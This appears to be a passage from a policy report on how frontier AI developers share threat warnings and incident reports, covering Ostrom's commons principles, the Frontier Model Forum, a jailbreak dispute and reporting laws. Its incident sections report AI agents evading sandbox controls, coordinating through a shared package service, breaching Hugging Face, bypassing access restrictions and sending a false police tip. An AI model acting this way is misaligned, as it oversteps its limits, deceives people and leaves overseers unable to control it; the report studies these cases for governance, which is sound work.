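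It is harder to rule out that success produces the principles. A prosperous community can afford guards and a court. Trouble can also lead a community to adopt them. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 community forests in India in which forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once their forest was in trouble. The laboratory results best address this problem, since the experimenters decided who could talk and who could impose fines. They support a causal role for communication and for penalties that follow a discussion, but provide little evidence about nested enterprises or official recognition.

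Critics also point out that the communities Ostrom studied were settled and uniform. Her laboratory groups had no shared history and still made agreements quickly, so generations of acquaintance can't be essential. But those groups had only eight members with equal resources, and the experimenters had told them exactly how the pool worked. Other critics argue that her principle of clear boundaries is too rigid for places where conditions change. Herders in the Sahel, for example, use overlapping zones and negotiate access as they go. Some of these critics say they want boundaries that can move, not open access.

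Cox and colleagues also discuss a criticism of graduated sanctions. In the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe, villagers who shared water preferred to take the time to reach consensus rather than impose penalties, and they relied on ties of family, church and work. Formal penalties may be unnecessary where people depend on each other in many other ways.

The criticism about power is the most troubling. A researcher may record collective choice in a community where everyone can vote in an assembly but a few powerful members or officials make the real decisions. Outsiders can also overwhelm a working system. At Chilika Lake in India, newcomers competed with traditional fishing communities in the 1990s, and the conflict ended with four people being shot. Ostrom did describe how governments nationalised forests and abolished local rules, then lacked the staff to enforce their own. Her principle about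 the right to organise addresses such government interference, but it offers little protection against a powerful member or a rich newcomer.

### How AI developers differ

There are few enough frontier AI developers for them all to meet and talk, which is an advantage, given how much talking helped in the laboratory. But they are also large. A sharing group that loses one of its five developers may lose a fifth of its reports, while a rota of 100 fishers can carry on without one of them. Fines of a few pennies, like those in medieval Castellón, also wouldn't deter a company that spends billions.

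AI also changes much faster than a canal or a fishing ground. The Alanya rota took a decade to develop, but AI developers release new models within months, so a sharing rule may be out of date before they learn whether it works.

Frontier AI developers are also more intense rivals than the people Ostrom studied. A Valencian farmer gains little when his neighbour's crops fail, and participants in Ostrom's experiments gained nothing directly when someone else lost money. The experiments therefore left out the motive a developer has to withhold safety information when it can profit from a competitor's accident.

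Developers' contributions are also harder to see. The players in the laboratory didn't know who had cheated, but they saw the group's total and could work out what it should have been. Developers have no total to compare, so they can't tell whether a month without reports means there was nothing to report.

The last difference affects what counts as success. Baggio and colleagues called a case successful if the resource lasted and its users got along. That standard makes sense for fishers, who go hungry if they deplete their waters. But developers could meet it by agreeing to share very little information, which would harm outsiders.

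### Applying the principles to AI

Several researchers have adapted Ostrom's principles to digital resources. In *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance*, Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues (2021) turned them into questions for groups that manage shared data. They extended monitoring to cover data quality as well as data use, and suggested that penalties take account of intent and harm.

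*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) classifies AI institutions by what they share and how they govern it. Its taxonomy crosses five layers (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) with Ostrom's eight principles to make a grid of 40 cells. Monitoring, for example, becomes the ability to audit where data came from, how a model behaves and how much energy it uses. The right to organise becomes legal recognition for bodies such as trusts and cooperatives.

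An institution can be strong on some of Ostrom's principles and weak on others. Garrido-Merchán describes a group of health organisations that train a model together without pooling their raw data. The group has clear boundaries, monitoring and collective choice, but its graduated sanctions are weak. A public computing programme is strong on monitoring but weak on collective choice.

This scheme has no separate layer for threat warnings and incident reports. They fit best in the knowledge and evaluation layer, which covers benchmarks, documentation standards and shared software tools. Garrido-Merchán argues that these resources deteriorate without upkeep even though anyone can copy them, because a neglected benchmark leaks into training data and stops measuring anything useful. Incident reports differ from benchmarks in that a developer exposes its own failure by sharing one, whereas benchmark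 contributors usually want people to use their work. The taxonomy can help identify an exchange that has no penalties for failing to share information, but the evidence that penalties would help still comes from studies of canals, forests and laboratory games.

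## How do warnings about threats pass between rival developers?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. They wanted it to build trusted, secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks, but it began with less sensitive work. The earliest entry on its *Publications* page explains red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The Forum announced its first director in October 2023 and its first research grants in April 2024, and Amazon and Meta joined that May.

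The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025, 20 months after its launch, that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers on what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed. The agreement covers three categories of information.

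| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks; inputs designed to make a model fail; harmful material planted in training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Likely attackers, their methods, and technical traces of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; acting autonomously |

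A single case can produce all three kinds of information. Suppose a developer discovers that a spy agency used a new jailbreak to make the developer's model write attack code. Rivals that receive a warning can test the jailbreak on their own models, search their records for the agency's accounts, and check whether their next models can write such code too.

The agreement is voluntary and deliberately narrow. It is meant for serious risks to national security and public safety, so a chatbot's bad medical advice would presumably fall outside it. It also has no separate category for accidents. If a model broke out of a test environment by itself, its developer could report the model's ability to act autonomously without explaining what had gone wrong.

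Before the agreement, the Forum had tried out sharing by helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI gave up little because they had decided to publish anyway, so this was an easier test than sharing a warning that a company would rather keep quiet.

The agreement also leaves out some of the companies that could use the warnings. FAR.AI got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 cheaply, but Grok's developer, xAI, was not among the six members that the Forum's director listed in June 2026. Outside researchers who find a jailbreak are not part of the exchange either. According to Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report one, so a researcher whose attack also works on other companies' models may have no clear way to warn them.

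### A warning from Amazon to Anthropic

The best-documented warning from one Forum member to another concerned Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. Within days of Fable 5's release on 9 June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it into identifying software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

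*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. He added that the hacking abilities of all companies' frontier models worried him. The Miami Herald (2026) instead describes Amazon engineers giving a report to the Commerce Department on 12 June, though both may have happened.

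The government moved quickly once it knew. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said that officials called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. They cited a national security threat but gave no details. That evening the Commerce Department banned foreign nationals from using either model without its approval. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

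The Trump administration and Anthropic disagree about whether Anthropic took the warning seriously. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports the administration's side. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was minor and that other available models could do the same things.

Anthropic later published test results to support this. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested could reproduce the code for exploiting one of the vulnerabilities. Even so, the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.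 The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

It is unclear whether the Forum played any part in this. Amazon could have contacted Anthropic directly, and neither Herrera and Nolan nor Anthropic mentions the Forum's private channel. They also don't mention any warning to Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI before the news broke, though a similar technique might have worked on those companies' models. Amazon is also an unusual rival because it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it had its own reasons to want Fable 5 fixed.

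This case differs from the five-developer game, in which the developer that writes a report is the one harmed by it. Amazon found a flaw in Anthropic's product, and Anthropic lost its two newest models for 19 days as a result. If developers expect a warning to reach the government and lead to a ban, they have a reason to let fewer outsiders test their models and to dispute the severity of the flaws those outsiders find.

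The severity scale that Anthropic began drafting with other companies could shorten such disputes. The draft that Anthropic published after the ban rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond what existing tools already offer. If a jailbreak had helped a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, before it became known in 2021, the rating would have been high. The same jailbreak would get a 0 today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

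Amazon's jailbreak would probably score very low on this scale if Anthropic's test results are right. That is convenient for Anthropic, which drafted the scale while its own product was in dispute. The draft limits this bias by letting reviewers raise a calculated rating but never lower it. An industry body may also be a more credible owner of the scale than one developer. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws.

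### What the Forum has disclosed

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* is the fullest public account of the channel's results. The Forum reported that members had "successfully shared" the information that the agreement covers, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The shared information included security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols.

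The mention of repositories suggests that members exchange whole collections of attacks as well as single alerts. A collection can be more useful, since a developer can run all of it against a new model before release. Members had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test data for dual-use prompts, requests that could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The Forum planned to release more about this work later in the year.

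In the update, though, the Forum did not disclose how many warnings members had sent, how many members had sent any, or whether a warning had led to a particular repair. The Forum has good reasons to keep the contents of warnings secret, but publishing a yearly total would not help an attacker, and it would let outsiders see whether the exchange is busy or handles only a few reports a year.

In June, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee that all six members had joined what he called a "side agreement" on sharing. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) puts the Forum's funding for security research and evaluations at more than $10 million but gives no comparable number for warnings. Meserole wanted sharing channels to focus on information recipients can act on and asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows companies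 to share.

Meserole also argued that the hacking abilities of the newest models should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would reach 87% by early 2026. Most of the leading models scored about 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. He concluded that officials who were surprised should respond by strengthening the existing channels.

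But keeping governments informed was part of the Forum's job from the beginning. In February 2026 its private channel was still for members only, and the Forum said it would set up further channels to governments "as needed". Many developers have their own arrangements with CAISI, the US government office that tests frontier models, and the Forum publishes research that anyone can read. If officials were still surprised, as Meserole suggests, these routes had not worked very well.

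### Pooling evidence of model copying

Outsiders know more about how developers share evidence of another threat, *adversarial distillation*. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. This is a normal way to make a smaller version of one's own product. Distillation is adversarial when someone uses it to copy another company's model without permission.

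Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models. It called the collaboration rare.

Pooling evidence could help developers detect copying that each would miss alone. Suppose three companies each investigate any group of accounts that sends it more than 100,000 suspicious questions in a week. Someone trying to copy their models could send 80,000 to each company, or 240,000 in total, without being investigated. If the companies compare payment details or the wording of the questions, they can recognise that the accounts belong together.

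The developers present copying as a safety problem. The Frontier Model Forum warned in its February 2026 issue brief, *Adversarial Distillation*, that copiers may reproduce a model's main abilities without its safety measures. Meserole told Congress that the danger grows when copiers release such a model openly, because attackers can then use it without worrying about safeguards. This concern is reasonable, but copying also threatens the developers' business, since a competitor can obtain a model's abilities without paying the high cost of developing them.

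Companies should find this information easier to share than news of their own failures. A developer that reports a copier presents itself as a victim, so it has less to fear from regulators or customers. It also benefits when its rivals act on the report, because the copier competes with all of them. In the five-developer game, a report lowers its author's payoff by 3 and brings it no direct benefit. Suppose instead that a report on a copier lowers the author's payoff by only 1, and that each rival that blocks the copier raises it by 0.5. If all four rivals block the copier, the author has a net gain of 1 even if no one ever sends it a report in return, so free riding is no longer a problem.

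The public record fits this reasoning. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Forum all published or sent warnings about distillation between 12 and 23 February 2026. Meserole gave distillation its own part of his testimony and said legal guidance on it would be especially valuable. The reported exchange between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also has named participants and a clear purpose, details the Forum has not given for any exchange of jailbreaks under its agreement.

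This is still weak evidence that companies share more readily to protect their property. They have good reason to publicise a complaint against Chinese copiers, especially if they want the government's help, but publicising a jailbreak could help attackers. Members may exchange jailbreaks just as often without outsiders hearing about it. Settling the question would require counts of both kinds of report.

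### How banks share warnings

Banks have had longer to work out how competitors can warn each other. Their ISAC for pooling security warnings, FS-ISAC, dates from 1999 and has thousands of member firms. Membership is tiered, and larger institutions pay more. A bank that has suffered an attack can report it anonymously so that others can learn from it.

FS-ISAC also uses the Traffic Light Protocol to label information by how far recipients may pass it on. Red information is only for the individuals who receive it. Amber information can go to people in the recipient's organisation, and sometimes its clients, who need it to protect themselves. Green information can circulate within the wider security community, and anyone may publish information marked clear.

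These labels would suit a jailbreak well because the appropriate audience grows over time. A developer could mark the working prompt red while a few engineers at each company test it, then amber when more staff need to help with repairs. Once the models were safe, it could release a general description as green or clear. The labels depend on trust, however, because they don't prevent a recipient from forwarding a message.

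Anonymity would protect AI developers much less than it protects banks, unless the group of developers became a lot larger. A bank's anonymous report could have come from any of thousands of institutions. In a group of six developers, each recipient can rule itself out, which leaves five candidates. Details in the report may also reveal who wrote it, for example if the jailbreak exploits a feature that only one company's model has.

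Good rules also don't ensure that members contribute. Few respondents to the 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cited had reported an incident to an ISAC. The survey is old, and some respondents may not have belonged to an ISAC, so it can't show how many FS-ISAC members contribute now. But it is a reason not to treat a long membership list as evidence of active sharing.

### Plans for an AI ISAC

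In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed a similar body for AI, an AI-ISAC, to share information about threats to AI security. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

Progress on the AI information-sharing center was slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security, was also absent from the AI task force the White House formed that autumn.

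Some existing organisations would prefer not to have a new centre. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own ISAC, argues for using existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating institutions from scratch. IT-ISAC and Meserole's organisation both run channels that a new centre might compete with, so they have an interest in opposing one. Their advice still has merit, because another centre could divide the same reports and analysts between more organisations.

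However, a hospital or power company that relies on an AI model may need to know about a jailbreak but can't join an exchange that admits only frontier developers. An ISAC that already serves its industry could pass on the warning if the developers were willing to share it. Whether information can leave the Forum therefore matters more than the proposal for a new centre.

Security specialists want better sharing in some form. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at RAND, a policy institute, and the testing firm Irregular, draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations. These experts ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, behind only a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The rankings don't show whether the government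 should found a new centre or extend an old one.

### The federal clearinghouse

An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a different kind of exchange, a clearinghouse to coordinate how government and critical industries look for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and distribute fixes. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) describes a panel discussion in which participants broadly agreed that something like this was necessary. Organisations were struggling to process dozens of new vulnerabilities a day.

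In mid-July, the White House announced the launch of an AI and cybersecurity coordination group. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the group brings together leading AI developers and companies that provide essential services, so that they can share what they find and avoid duplicating work. The Treasury, the National Cyber Director's office, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency were responsible for setting it up. The group includes developers of open-source models, which anyone can download, but the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, did not specify which developers were involved. Anthropic had promised to take part two weeks before the announcement.

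Law360's *White House Unveils New AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* describes the clearinghouse's aim as using AI to find and repair cyber vulnerabilities. If an AI model discovers a flaw in a power station's software, the clearinghouse can connect the model's developer with the station's operator. But the operator can't repair a jailbreak, which is a flaw in the AI model itself, so the clearinghouse can't replace the Forum's channel for warnings between AI developers.

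The clearinghouse was meant to help with problems like the PHP flaws, but in October, three months after its launch, the flaws leaked despite an embargo. One leak is weak evidence of how well the clearinghouse works, but it shows that having an official place to coordinate doesn't ensure that everyone who knows a secret will keep it.

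## How do developers learn of each other's incidents?

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken actions on real websites that nobody had asked for. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four kinds: exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on Claude's own web tool. Anthropic described the real-world effects as minimal. It didn't name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to, and it left out some details for the same reason.

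Much of what outsiders know about the two best-known cases came from officials and reporters. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, wrote that Anthropic had given the model a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and submitted the real form. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

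The other case began when Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the tip went to spam and never reached an investigator, and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them.

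The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). It contacted the State Department on 8 October and the White House task force on 9 October, the day it published its report. Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72 of the 83 days before publication. The police called the delay "unacceptable", but a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have shortened only the last 11 days.

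### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had much earlier clues to its own worst incident of the year, the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to May, when the company was training new research models in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). Many of the AI agents were not allowed to use the internet or contact each other, but they could all reach Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages. They found they could leave messages for each other there, and they also got Artifactory, which had internet access, to send requests for them.

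In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents' traffic crashed Artifactory on 4 July. Security staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, but the people leading the response didn't know the message board existed or why it mattered. By 8 July the agents had built another message board.

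OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some searched other companies' computers for answers. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators linked it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

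The victim detected the attack and published a warning before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Eight weeks had passed since the first agent got onto the internet. Much of that delay arose because what one team at OpenAI saw in May did not reach the people who needed it in July. A company can't use an information exchange to warn other companies until it recognises that it has something to warn them about.

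By 8 July OpenAI had told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about one of the flaws the agents had used. The manufacturer is the obvious company to tell about a software flaw because it can repair the flaw for every customer. But JFrog could not warn other AI developers that agents kept in separate sandboxes might use shared software to cooperate. Rivals running similar tests needed that warning, and OpenAI's published timeline lists no notice to them before the public announcement.

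### Learning from announcements

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs for similar problems, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations.

The search missed some runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth break-in in August, while collecting records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration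 mistake had connected it.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it told those affected | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude breaks into an outside system during a test | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 21 July |
| Claude submits visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
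| Claude sends a false tip to police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

If Anthropic had found the January break-in promptly and told its competitors, they would have had reason to check their own test environments six months before the attack on Hugging Face. Those checks might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI's agents broke through their restrictions, whereas a mistake had left Claude's internet connection open. But a search for unexpected internet traffic could have uncovered either problem.

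A supplier can also learn about incidents at several developers. One evaluation partner had built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases, and the testing firm Irregular had to warn four developers about breaches. Such a firm can notice a fault that recurs across clients, even if each client sees only its own case. But it depends on those clients for business and may have promised them confidentiality, so developers can't count on it to tell them about each other's incidents.

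Government testers have fewer commercial reasons than developers to keep incidents quiet. The UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own report on 4 August, so every developer could read about the problem more than two months before Anthropic released its analysis. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

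Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, concluded from the attack on his company that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Delangue has a commercial interest in openness, but Anthropic's search supports his claim. In September, OpenAI announced a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developer intended, and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, 2026).

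Public announcements are still an unreliable way for developers to learn of each other's incidents. The developer making the announcement chooses when to publish and how much to include, and attackers and lawyers read it too. Anthropic's October report sensibly left out details that could have exposed weaknesses in other organisations' systems, but a confidential report to other developers could have included more of those details. Outsiders also know little about how companies decide what to disclose. US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic for its internal rules on when staff must tell the company's leaders, the people affected and the government.

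### What developers must report

Governments have begun to require some incident reports. The table shows the main requirements as of early December 2026.

| Requirement and status | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Do other developers see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | Certain incidents involving injury, death, catastrophic harm or a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | No, but anonymised yearly summaries start in 2027 |
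| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Serious safety incidents, in terms similar to California's | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No, but the office is to publish yearly reports |
| EU Code of Practice, a voluntary way to meet a legal duty that has applied since August 2025 | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | Deaths, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No |
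| White House statement of 9 October 2026 | All AI companies | "Incidents involving their models", with no further definition | "Immediately" | The government, those affected and the public | Only what the company publishes |

*California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to report only four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is tampering with or theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if this leads to death or injury. The second is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that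 catastrophe has become materially more likely.

The visa applications and the police tip probably meet none of these definitions, because nobody was injured and a false statement to the police does not deceive the developer. The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify. It injured nobody either, but the agents got around OpenAI's controls, so the answer would depend on whether they used deception and how much they raised the risk of catastrophe. The law was passed to give the state evidence about dangerous AI, but it may not have required developers to report any of the year's best-known incidents.

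The European deadlines are shorter for some kinds of harm. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the EU's AI Act still requires non-signatories with such models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

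The White House statement is the broadest of the four requirements and has the weakest legal basis. The Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, issued it on the day Anthropic told the task force about the visa applications. The statement said notification was "not optional", but it cited no statute and, as Curi and colleagues noted, named no penalties. It appealed instead to an agreement AI companies had made with President Trump in September. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump has called that agreement "morally binding" and that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October.

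It isn't clear what "immediately" means. Anthropic told the police about the false tip nine days after finding it, which would have met a 15-day deadline but missed a 72-hour one. At its October meeting the task force assigned Emil Michael, a defence under-secretary, to design a reporting system meant to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. In November the task force also urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

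### Up to governments, not across to rivals

All four requirements can send information to a government, but none requires a developer to warn its competitors directly. In Valencia, by contrast, the farmers watched each other. If an AI developer reports an accident to California, its nearest rival may not learn of it, even though the rival could be running the same kind of test that week.

Governments could pass on what they learn from incident reports to other developers. California's SB 53 lets officials send the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. It does not list other developers as recipients, and it exempts the reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce anonymised summaries every year, according to a guide to the law by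 the security company ObjectSecurity. None had appeared by early December 2026 because the first was not yet due.

A yearly summary is likely to help legislators more than engineers. Suppose developers reported three losses of control. A legislator can use that number to judge whether the problem is growing, but an engineer needs to know which software the agents exploited and what would have stopped them. Adding those details could reveal which company was involved, and engineers could still wait a year for them.

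In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) examined SB 53 a year after it passed. They call the law a critical first step and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Risks that were hypothetical when California designed its approach, including unauthorised access to outside databases, have since been documented, and Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and serious. They conclude that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and to decide how to sort the reports by urgency.

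The Carnegie report is mainly about what governments need to know, so it supports fuller incident reports more directly than it supports sharing them with rival developers. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

There may be many more reportable events than the public has heard about. Linford (2026) reports in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the Hugging Face breach. A court case can make facts public, but it does so late and gives every other developer a reason to be careful about what it writes down.

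Federal agencies have come closer to an arrangement that would serve developers. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends that developers coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. But the practices are voluntary, and public sharing has the drawbacks already described. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May, but the agency's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists the sharing of incident information as future work.

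Government reporting requirements could make it easier for rival developers to share incident reports. If a law already requires a developer to investigate an accident and write a report, sending competitors a copy requires no further investigation or writing. But the copy could still leak, embarrass the company or help a rival. These risks may well deter developers more than the work does, so legal duties alone probably won't get them to start sharing.

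### Near misses

Whether an incident caused harm is a poor guide to whether other developers should hear about it. A model's false tip may mislead detectives or go to spam, depending partly on luck, but the fault in the model is the same. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm", which includes near misses. California legislators, by contrast, narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis.

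Suppose five developers each see their agents cross a forbidden boundary 20 times a year, and one crossing in 50 does harm. Together they have 100 crossings a year, two of them harmful. If one fault causes five of the 100, each developer sees it about once a year and may dismiss it as a fluke. If they pooled reports of all their crossings, they would see the fault five times a year and recognise a pattern. If they reported only harmful crossings, the fault would appear in a report about once every ten years.

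The federal practices define a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not they cause harm or affect anyone outside the company. A *control near miss* stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Hoefer describes channels for reporting both to NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA. Jailbreaks fall outside the definition of a control incident because the agent is following an attacker's instructions.

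This definition would have made a difference in the Hugging Face case. When OpenAI's agents got onto the internet on 26 May, they had harmed no outsider, so a rule based on harm would not have required a report. But they had compromised a limit on their task, which looks like a control incident under the federal definition. A report at that point would have come more than six weeks before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. However, the practices didn't exist until October, and a report would also have depended on staff realising how serious the event was.

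Reports of near misses could easily overwhelm the people who read them. Anthropic's scan flagged 9.2 million records for closer review, and the only incidents it found as serious as a break-in were the four break-ins Anthropic already knew about. A useful definition of a near miss has to exclude nearly all the other flagged records. This supports the Frontier Model Forum's preference for keeping near misses out of mandatory reporting.

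The Forum's sharing agreement has no category for accidents. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades developers on safety, also found it unclear how members were using the agreement. A near miss can therefore be too minor for the law to cover and outside what the voluntary exchange usually handles. Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, recommend extending reporting systems to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports.

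### Incident databases

Anyone, including small developers and hospitals, can consult public databases of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database collects cases largely from press reports and public submissions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents in the news. The monitor also records *hazards*, events that could plausibly have led to harm, so it can include near misses if journalists report them.

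These collections can show which kinds of harm are becoming more common, and they preserve cases that companies might prefer people to forget. But they can't include undisclosed incidents. For example, no database could have listed the false police tip in August, because neither Anthropic nor the police knew about it then.

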